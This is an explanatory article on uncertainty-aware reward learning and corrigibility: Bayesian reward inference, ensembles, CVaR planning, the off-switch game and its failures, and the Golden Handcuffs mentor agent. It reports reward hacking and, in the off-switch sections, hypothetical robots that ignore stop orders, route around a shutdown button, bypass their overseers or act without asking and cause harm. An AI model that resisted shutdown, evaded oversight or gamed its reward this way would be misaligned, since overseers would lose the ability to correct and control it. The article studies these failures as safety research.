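# Does uncertainty-aware reward learning make AI agents less risky outside benchmarks?

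## How an agent can be unsure of its goal, and what it can do about it

Uncertainty-aware reward learning is a group of methods by which a machine infers from human behaviour what people want it to do, and estimates how far off that inference may be. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves, by trial and error, at collecting a numerical reward. A programmer can write the reward by hand for chess or a video game. But driving a car or answering medical questions involves so many considerations that a written rule tends to leave some out, so researchers have the machine learn the reward from people's demonstrations, corrections or choices. An agent could use the estimate of error to avoid actions whose value it does not know, or to consult someone before taking them. How this works in theory is much clearer than how well it works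 where mistakes do real harm.

### Rewards and proxies

An agent is anything that observes a situation, acts, and observes the result, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model with access to tools. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A reward function scores states or actions, and the return is the sum of those scores over a run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Because chance affects the return, researchers rank policies by their average return.

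The true reward scores what people want, but the agent has no access to it and works from a proxy reward that a person wrote or a program learned. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a household robot to show how easily a proxy can misrank outcomes. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the robot's proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. It therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values the first at 1 point and the second at 2. Adding the bedroom to the proxy removes the problem, but only because the rooms matter equally. If the owner instead values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3, a proxy that counts each room as 1 will rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen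 alone (truly worth 3).

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that if the agent may randomise freely among its actions, every pair is hackable except those that rank all policies identically and those in which one function gives every policy the same return. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not whether training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

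Such reversals are common enough in training to have a name, reward hacking. The agent scores well on the proxy by behaving in ways that do badly on the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and never finished the course. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links the pattern to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy score goes along with real quality. Further optimisation pushes the system towards outputs unlike anything in the data behind the proxy, where the proxy stops tracking quality. A measure of uncertainty should be most useful for these unfamiliar outputs.

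### Learning a reward from people

The older approach starts from demonstrations. A person drives the route or plays the game, and an algorithm searches for reward functions under which that behaviour makes sense. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Most versions assume a demonstrator who is roughly rational, so that better actions are more probable but mistakes happen. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best average return still attainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The probability that the demonstrator takes that action is then

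$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes almost certain.

Some tasks are too hard for anyone to demonstrate, although a layperson can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. An answer took three to five seconds, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand of them. To turn choices into scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $R(A)$ is the total reward of clip $A$, then

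$$P(A \succ B \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}$$

The model works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the odds that one beats the other. With $\beta = 1$, clips with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and if clip $A$'s reward is higher by two, it is preferred with probability 0.88. Language-model developers use the same formula to compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips, and they call the fitted network a reward model.

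Neither kind of data singles out one reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of an expert who keeps steering back to one state, from which it sometimes reaches two others by chance. The behaviour fits a reward in any of the three states. Even with unlimited demonstrations, several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

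The response of Ramachandran and Amir was to keep all the candidates and give each a probability. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the prior, the probability of a candidate reward before seeing any human data $D$. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ comes from one of the two formulas above, multiplied over all the observed actions or choices, and $P(D)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior over rewards. For example, suppose two candidates each have a prior of one half. Candidate 1 gives clip $A$ two points more reward than clip $B$, while candidate 2 gives both clips the same reward. If a person picks $A$, a choice with probability 0.88 under candidate 1 and 0.5 under candidate 2, the posterior for candidate 1 rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5), or 0.64. Three more independent choices of the same kind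 raise it to about 0.9. A candidate whose prior is zero stays at zero whatever people choose, because the rule multiplies by the prior.

The calculation is slow with demonstrations because finding $Q^*$ for each candidate reward requires solving the whole planning problem. Comparisons avoid that step. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) first compressed video frames into a few learned features, and could then draw 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop. For demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues modelled the $Q^*$ values directly and deduced the rewards from them, which let their method, QVIRL, learn from raw screen images. Faster methods can give less reliable error bars. In 100 random grid worlds of 8 by 8 squares, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, while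 those of AVRIL, an earlier method that also scales to larger problems, contained it in 52%.

For large neural networks most researchers settle for an ensemble. They train several reward models for the same task, with different random starting weights and sometimes different samples of the data, and treat the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. With $K$ models that means

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

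The models should agree where training data are plentiful, but nothing makes them agree far from the data. An ensemble is therefore a rough substitute for a posterior. Christiano and colleagues used one to pick the comparisons on which its members disagreed most, called the procedure "a crude approximation", and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods for language models, reports that ensembles are the most common choice and that no single method is consistently best. It also explains that two models can rank every answer identically and still differ by a constant, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. That constant would inflate $u$ for no reason unless training keeps the scores centred on zero. The opposite failure, in which all the members share an error and $u$ stays small, is harder to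 correct.

### Missing knowledge and noisy judges

Disagreement among models differs from disagreement among people. Suppose an ensemble of models predicts, on average, a probability of 0.5 that a person will prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$. Every model might give 0.5 because people are evenly split on this pair, or half the models might give 0.95 and the other half 0.05. More data would resolve the models' disagreement in the second case, but it wouldn't change the split among people in the first.

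Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. *JUCAL* (2026) gives noise in labels as an example of the aleatoric kind, and human judgements contain plenty of it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates slips and unclear instructions, which better procedures can fix, from disagreements that arise because annotators have different beliefs and experiences. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a single theme. Most annotators' ratings varied less than chance would predict, but the amount of variation ranged continuously, with no clear division between good and bad annotators. Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes a 10% chance that the person answers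 at random, because people still make errors when one clip is plainly better.

An agent that mistakes noise in people's answers for its own ignorance will keep asking questions without learning anything. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because the agent dismisses as noise something it could have learned.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data would remove. It constructs a case in which the data contain no information about some hidden fact, so more data from the same source leave the uncertainty unchanged, but one observation from elsewhere removes it. Similarly, a delivery robot that works only in summer will learn nothing about ice from ten more summers, but might learn enough from one winter morning. This matters for safety because the hazards that people worry about most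 are often missing from ordinary data.

### Why a posterior alone does not make an agent cautious

An agent with a posterior still needs a rule for acting on it. The obvious rule is to maximise expected return, averaged over all the candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent following this rule might as well have no posterior. For any fixed policy $\pi$, the environment and the policy determine how often the agent visits each state $s$. Call that weight $w_\pi(s)$. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards, $V^\pi(R) = \sum_s w_\pi(s)R(s)$, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

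$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(R)] = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] = V^\pi(\mathbb{E}[R])$$

The best policy under the posterior is therefore the best policy for a single reward function, the posterior mean. If one agent is nearly certain that a path is worth 3 points and another thinks 103 and −97 are equally likely, both treat the path as worth 3.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that Bayesian methods that infer a posterior over rewards often plan with its mean or with the single most probable reward, while research on risk-averse planning had mostly assumed a known reward and focused on risk from the environment. The proof, however, applies only to an agent that learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. An agent that can gather more information about the reward may have reason to do so even if it aims only to maximize its average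 reward.

### Caution, questions and handing over

The first use of uncertainty is risk-averse planning, which ranks policies by how they perform under the less favourable plausible rewards. Its strictest form considers only the worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach, training policies against a whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue that worst-case planning is often too cautious, because a robot would avoid any unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it was lava. They consider planning with the mean too risky for driving or medicine. They add that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car should slow down for an unknown object in the road, whereas a vacuum cleaner's mistake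 on an unknown floor pattern would matter much less.

Two measures from finance lie between these extremes. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at a chosen low percentile. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X]$ is the largest $x$ for which the return $X$ is at least $x$ with probability $\alpha$ or more, so $\alpha = 0.95$ picks out the edge of the worst 5%. It takes no account of how bad things get beyond that edge, and finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average within the worst fraction. For a posterior made up of separate candidates the definition is

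$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

and ordinary linear programming can find the policy that maximises it. Their method combines CVaR with the mean, in proportions that the user sets.

Second, an uncertain agent can ask a person a question, update its posterior with the answer, and then act. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as one piece of evidence about the true reward, and notes that uncertainty makes both risk-averse planning and asking for help possible.

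An agent can also hand over to a person, who then decides or takes the controls. Brown and colleagues' paper on fast inference describes two systems, SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, that return control to the demonstrator in states where the learner's action would probably differ a lot from the demonstrator's. Neither needs a posterior over rewards to do this. Asking, waiting and handing over are all forms of deferral, and all take up somebody's time.

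Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour with a certain penalty of 10, or a shortcut across ground whose value to the owner is unclear. With probability 0.9 the ground is ordinary grass and the shortcut's penalty is 4. With probability 0.1 it is a newly planted bed and the penalty is 50. The robot can also ask the owner first, for a penalty of 1, and then take whichever route is better given the answer.

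| Option | Return if grass (0.9) | Return if planted (0.1) | Mean | Worst case | CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Shortcut | −4 | −50 | −8.6 | −50 | −27 |
| Ask first | −5 | −11 | −5.6 | −11 | −8 |

If the agent cannot ask, it takes the shortcut when it maximises the mean return, and the detour when it maximises the worst-case return or the CVaR. The shortcut's CVaR is −27 because the worst fifth of cases consists of the 10% in which the return is −50 and another 10% in which it is −4. VaR is less dependable here because a modest change of percentile reverses the decision. The shortcut's VaR is −4 at the worst fifth, which beats the detour, but −50 at the worst 5%.

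Asking has the best mean and the best CVaR. A robot that cares only about the average should accept a penalty of up to 4 for asking, because perfect information would raise the mean from −8.6 to −4.6. A strict worst-case planner would accept no penalty, even though asking helps on average, because its worst outcome is −10 if it takes the detour and −11 if it asks first. The result holds even if the owner answers at random one time in ten, in which case asking averages about −6.1. If the owner knows the ground, handing over control gives the same returns as asking, minus any penalty for having the owner steer.

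If we remove the planted bed from the robot's list of possibilities, the posterior puts probability 1 on grass. The mean, VaR, CVaR and worst case of the shortcut are then all −4, and asking could only lose the robot a point. Under every rule, the robot goes straight across, and it loses 50 if the bed is there. Changing the risk parameter can't make it cautious again, because the rules only take into account hypotheses that the agent holds. Researchers call a hypothesis space misspecified when it contains nothing close to the true reward.

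Even with a good posterior, the gain from caution can be small. Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the mean with policies that maximise the CVaR of the worst tenth, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward. With a slow method that samples the exact posterior, maximising CVaR instead of the mean raised CVaR by about 2 points and lowered the average over the posterior by about 4. With QVIRL, CVaR rose by less than 1 point, well within the standard error, and the average fell by 17. The best policy for the true reward scored −4 on CVaR, so a cautious agent would have rejected it. That policy made no effort to avoid the squares that the demonstrations had not covered, and they had covered at most 25 of the 64.

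### Risk and evidence

Risk here means a real chance of a large loss under the true reward, such as a collision, a harmful dose or a deleted database. A low average score only indicates poor performance, and a policy with a good average can still be risky, as the shortcut is. Excess caution mostly makes an agent less effective, but it can also create risk, for instance when a car stops dead on a motorway.

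A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that the researchers have. Outside benchmarks, nobody has chosen the situations for their suitability, nobody can look up the true reward, and somebody bears the consequences of a mistake. The evidence falls into four grades based on how closely it matches those conditions.

Grade 1 is a proof, or a simulation in which the researchers wrote the true reward. They can measure risk exactly, but they have usually also chosen the agent's hypotheses.

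Grade 2 brings people into a laboratory. The demonstrations, corrections or choices are real, slips included, and the tasks are short and harmless.

Grade 3 is a machine in the field, with real terrain and faulty sensors, and usually an engineer ready to stop it.

Grade 4 is live use with consequences, where people depend on the system and someone counts the harm.

Higher-grade evidence comes from conditions closer to those that matter, but it is often weaker on cause and effect. In a simulation, researchers can remove only the uncertainty estimate and rerun the same thousand episodes, which is rarely possible on a hillside or in a hospital. Some studies combine grades. Christiano and colleagues collected choices from real contractors, then scored many of the resulting agents by the simulator's own reward. Inverse reinforcement learning has already been used outside simulations, and Bajgar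 and colleagues cite worldwide route-finding in Google Maps and vehicles driving in heavy traffic. They add that these applications generally learn a single best estimate of the reward, with no measure of how wrong it might be.

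## Formal models: the off-switch game and an agent that hands over to a mentor

An agent can learn more about its reward while it acts if a person reaches for its off switch, because this is evidence about what the person wants. An agent that is unsure of its goal may therefore do better by not disabling the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game with one human, one robot and one decision. Much of the later theory of deferral builds on it.

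### The game

The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel, whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of $U$. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for a payoff of $U$, or switch the robot off, for a payoff of 0. Both players receive the same payoff because the robot aims to maximise the human's utility.

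A rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise, so waiting yields $\max(U,0)$. This quantity is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$.

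Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6, because the human blocks the action when $U$ is −20. If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, acting is worth 7, but deferring is still better, at 9.

The argument works only if the human's choice is evidence about $U$. If the robot treats the switch as a random event unrelated to $U$, waiting leads to either acting or being switched off by chance, so its expected utility can't be higher than that of the better of those two options.

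### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Let the human give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever $U$ is. In the first example the value of deferring becomes $0.6(1-e)\cdot 10 - 0.4e\cdot 20 = 6 - 14e$, which stays above 0 until $e$ reaches about 0.43. For the more confident robot it becomes $9 - 11e$, which falls below the 7 points for acting once $e$ exceeds about 0.18. The more confident the robot is, the less error it tolerates:

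| Probability that $U$ = +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the limit, a robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes (the opposite of $\beta$ in the formulas for learning from demonstrations). With $\beta = 5$, the human wrongly blocks an action worth +10 about 12% of the time but wrongly allows one worth −20 only about 2% of the time. The robot with 0.9 confidence then gets about 7.9 from deferring, still better than acting. If the robot's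 belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which the human's approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is the expected loss if overruling happened at random. The first offsets it when the robot is unsure and the human responds to what is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and this particular model of human error, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

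In numerical tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Further uncertainty made it more willing to defer to the human but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

How much human error the robot tolerates also depends on the stakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows this with an assistant called Rob that can book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Since Rob has so little to gain from asking, it stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. The error might come from a noisy microphone, or from Alice deceiving herself about what she wants.

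Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it will book the hotel whatever she answers. The off-switch result rests on the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. That theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the robot has no reason to avoid hearing the answer. Even this guarantee can fail for an agent that weights bad outcomes more heavily than their probability warrants, because such an agent may refuse free information that could mislead it. Risk-averse planning and willingness to ask are both supposed to make an uncertain agent safer, but the first can reduce the second.

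One reply is that a robot should overrule people who are probably mistaken, as the car overrules the toddler. Neth accepts this for a robot with a sensible prior. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't specify the right reward could rely on the robot's deference instead. They may find the right prior just as hard to specify.

### Agents that finish learning

In the game, the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, since a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the first example above can disable the switch and study the human until it knows $U$. That plan is worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human and more than the 4.6 from deferring to a human who errs one time in ten.

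Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned this from their behaviour, it no longer has a reason to defer, and any uncertainty that no observation could resolve averages out into one fixed goal. If the robot can foresee this, it may resist being switched off today in order to pursue the better-informed goal later. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a message from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI might well ask people about the colour, but it would keep making paperclips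 whatever they answered.

Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has learned what people want no longer needs correcting, so it does no harm if its deference fades. For example, the robot in the bottom row of the table is right to act alone if its 99.9% confidence is justified. This reply is sound if the truth was among the robot's hypotheses from the start. If it wasn't, more data will make the robot confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits best, and its deference will still fade.

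### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single programming error makes a robot ignore an order to stop. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, the robot's code has a sign error, and it believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is better for either value of $\theta$, so it can only interpret an order to stop as a human mistake. In the 5% of cases in which the code is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, it ignores the order and loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, which is more than the human can hope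 to gain in the other cases.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route and the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when its code is correct. Setting that reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button lowers its total reward, but fails if avoiding the button raises it even slightly.

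The off-switch theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey argues that a robot that deferred only because it was uncertain would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally infeasible. Carey also argues that people need an off switch most when the other safeguards have failed, and would rather rely on one small, verified module than on an entire prior being free of errors.

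Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the lesson of the off-switch game by arguing that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that carrying on would be catastrophic, so an agent with even a moderate concern for human preferences should take notice. The agent would ignore the request only if it were badly confused about those preferences or hardly cared about them, which is a much stronger assumption than that its goals are imperfect. This is a good argument against the idea that any flaw in an agent's goals leads it to resist shutdown. It doesn't help with Carey's robot, which is badly confused about human preferences because of one wrong sign.

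### Private information and incomplete preferences

In the original game the human knows everything relevant. A software agent that has just read a million lines of code will often know things that its supervisor doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that a robot may then do best by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational human. In their example, an assistant has obtained some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

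| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because the pair now gets the +3 from legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused.

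An assistant may defer less when the human has more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the assistant asks about only one kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

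Private information can also lead to harm. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Fetching an item at high speed would be worth −840 on a broken rack and +430 on a sound one. The human operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the retrieval worth +49 on average, so the operator would approve it if asked. The robot anticipates this and, because asking carries a penalty, fetches the item without asking and brings down the stack. Better uncertainty estimates would not have helped, because the robot was already certain of the hazard. The operator would have stopped it if both had understood a question from the robot to mean "this is dangerous".

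Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the game with a robot that learns from choices. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it represents its own uncertainty, though doing so does not guarantee that it will defer. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices as data, a robot with a single best estimate never deferred. Robots with three different approximations to the posterior all deferred in some cases and differed little from one another. The similarity is encouraging for practical systems, which always have to approximate, but the simulated human matched the robot's model.

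Benavoli and colleagues also consider people with incomplete preferences. Someone who cares about both cost and pollution may be unable to rank a cheap flight against a slow train, without being indifferent between them. If a survey forces a choice, the person may pick the flight today and the train tomorrow. A robot that assumes a single scale of value will treat the reversal as an error, and a robot that thinks people err often defers to them less. The remedy is to let people decline to choose and have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one.

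Other proposals secure shutdown without relying on uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction priority over any amount of success at the task, but they concede that this would be hard for a robot to learn from preference data. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of built-in utilities in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the original off-switch game to many steps, the incentive to allow oversight comes from the rewards that the agent learns. Another method trains agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad objects that such agents can miss out on large gains. In a small grid world where pressing a button gives the agent time to collect more coins, an agent of this kind presses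 it only some of the time, however many coins it would gain.

### Golden Handcuffs

Carey's demand that an agent be uncertain about everything that could matter can be met only in theory. AIXI, a theoretical agent from the early 2000s, plans with a prior that includes every environment a computer program could simulate. An environment whose shortest program has $k$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-k}$, so simpler environments count for more. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds pessimism to this agent and gives it one or more mentors, who are trusted people or programs that can take over.

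The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$ for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose, hence the name. At each step it calculates the best average future reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted. If the result is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. The agent also hands over at random times for a stretch of steps to learn from the mentors' strategies. The probability of starting such a stretch at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

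The larger $L$ is, the smaller the chance of disaster that is enough to trigger a handover. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, and can get at most 1 otherwise, its predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. This bound falls to −1 when $p = 2/(L+1)$, so a 2% chance of disaster is enough when $L = 99$, and a 0.2% chance is enough when $L = 999$.

The suspicion comes from the breadth of the prior. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent opening a certain valve, the prior includes a program describing a world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event occurs and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. This program predicts every past observation as well as the true one does, so the evidence doesn't favor the true program over it. If the event is simple to describe, the program is only slightly longer than the true one and keeps a noticeable share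 of the probability, which lowers the value the agent assigns to causing the event.

Under the safety theorem, whenever a sufficiently short program could single out the present moment as new, the predicted value is −1 or lower and a mentor takes over. So for any event that a program can recognise from the record of actions and observations, a large enough $L$ ensures that the optimising part of the agent is never the first to cause it. If the mentors never cause it either, it never happens. Even after the event first occurs, the agent cannot cause it without a mentor until it has happened many times, roughly in proportion to $L$.

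By the capability theorem, for large $T$, the agent's expected future reward is close to or above that of the best mentor in all but slightly more than $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, leaving aside mentors that it hardly ever selects. The agent acts alone most of the time. These results improve on those for the pessimistic Bayesian agent that Cohen and Marcus Hutter published in 2020, which judged its plans by unfavourable models of the world. They had proved only that it would eventually match a single mentor, not how long that would take, and their safety bound was looser.

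Avoiding more complicated events requires a larger $L$, which doubles with every extra bit in the event's description and is also multiplied by an unknown constant. "The valve is open" may be short, but "a patient has come to harm", described in terms of sensor readings, could run to thousands of bits. The theorem limits the expected number of safety handovers to $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a true environment described in only 100 bits, this limit is about 6.9 million. The actual number could be far smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that.

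The capability theorem assumes that the true environment is in the prior and never gives a negative reward. The safety theorem assumes nothing about the rewards and needs no definition of harm, but it does need the full universal prior and an exact calculation of value. To rule out a disaster, one must also assume that the mentors are safe. They don't have to recognise every dangerous action, but they must know a safe one, and they may have to find it in a situation they would never have got into themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor could not then stop.

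No computer can run this agent. Cohen and Hutter's earlier work shows how to adapt the prior to events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. A real system would need a learned model in place of the universal prior, and Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could serve, since they also tend to favour simple explanations. The safety proof, however, requires that some hypothesis of disaster remain for every simple event that has not yet happened. An ensemble of networks trained on the same uneventful data may contain no such hypothesis, and would then predict a high value when the system should hand over to the mentor. The system would also have to estimate the value, and an overestimate in an unfamiliar situation would likewise prevent a handover. The mentor would probably be a person with limited time, so engineers would have to lower $L$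 until that person could manage the handovers. Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to experiments to determine whether any setting is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

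## Two grid worlds with hidden hazards

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent suspects that any new event could bring disaster because its prior includes every computable world. An agent can be wary of the unfamiliar with much less computation if it knows what situation its reward was meant for. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that favours quick routes and prefers dirt to grass. Rob then meets lava, which she hadn't considered. If Rob takes her reward literally, it has no reason to go around the lava. But it can reason that she wrote the reward for a map without lava, so the reward doesn't reflect her opinion of lava.

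### A reward as evidence

In this setting a reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of the terrain. A route with feature counts $\phi$ scores $w^\top\phi$, the sum of the counts multiplied by their weights. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy that Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ the training map she had in mind, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts of the routes that a robot following the proxy takes on that map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the better those routes score under the true weights $w^*$:

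$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_v)\,dv$$

The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over every proxy $v$ that Alice could have written, where $\phi_v$ is the feature counts that $v$ would produce. This lets the robot compare what she wrote with what she might have written instead. Similarly, listeners who hear that some of the apples are red conclude that others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

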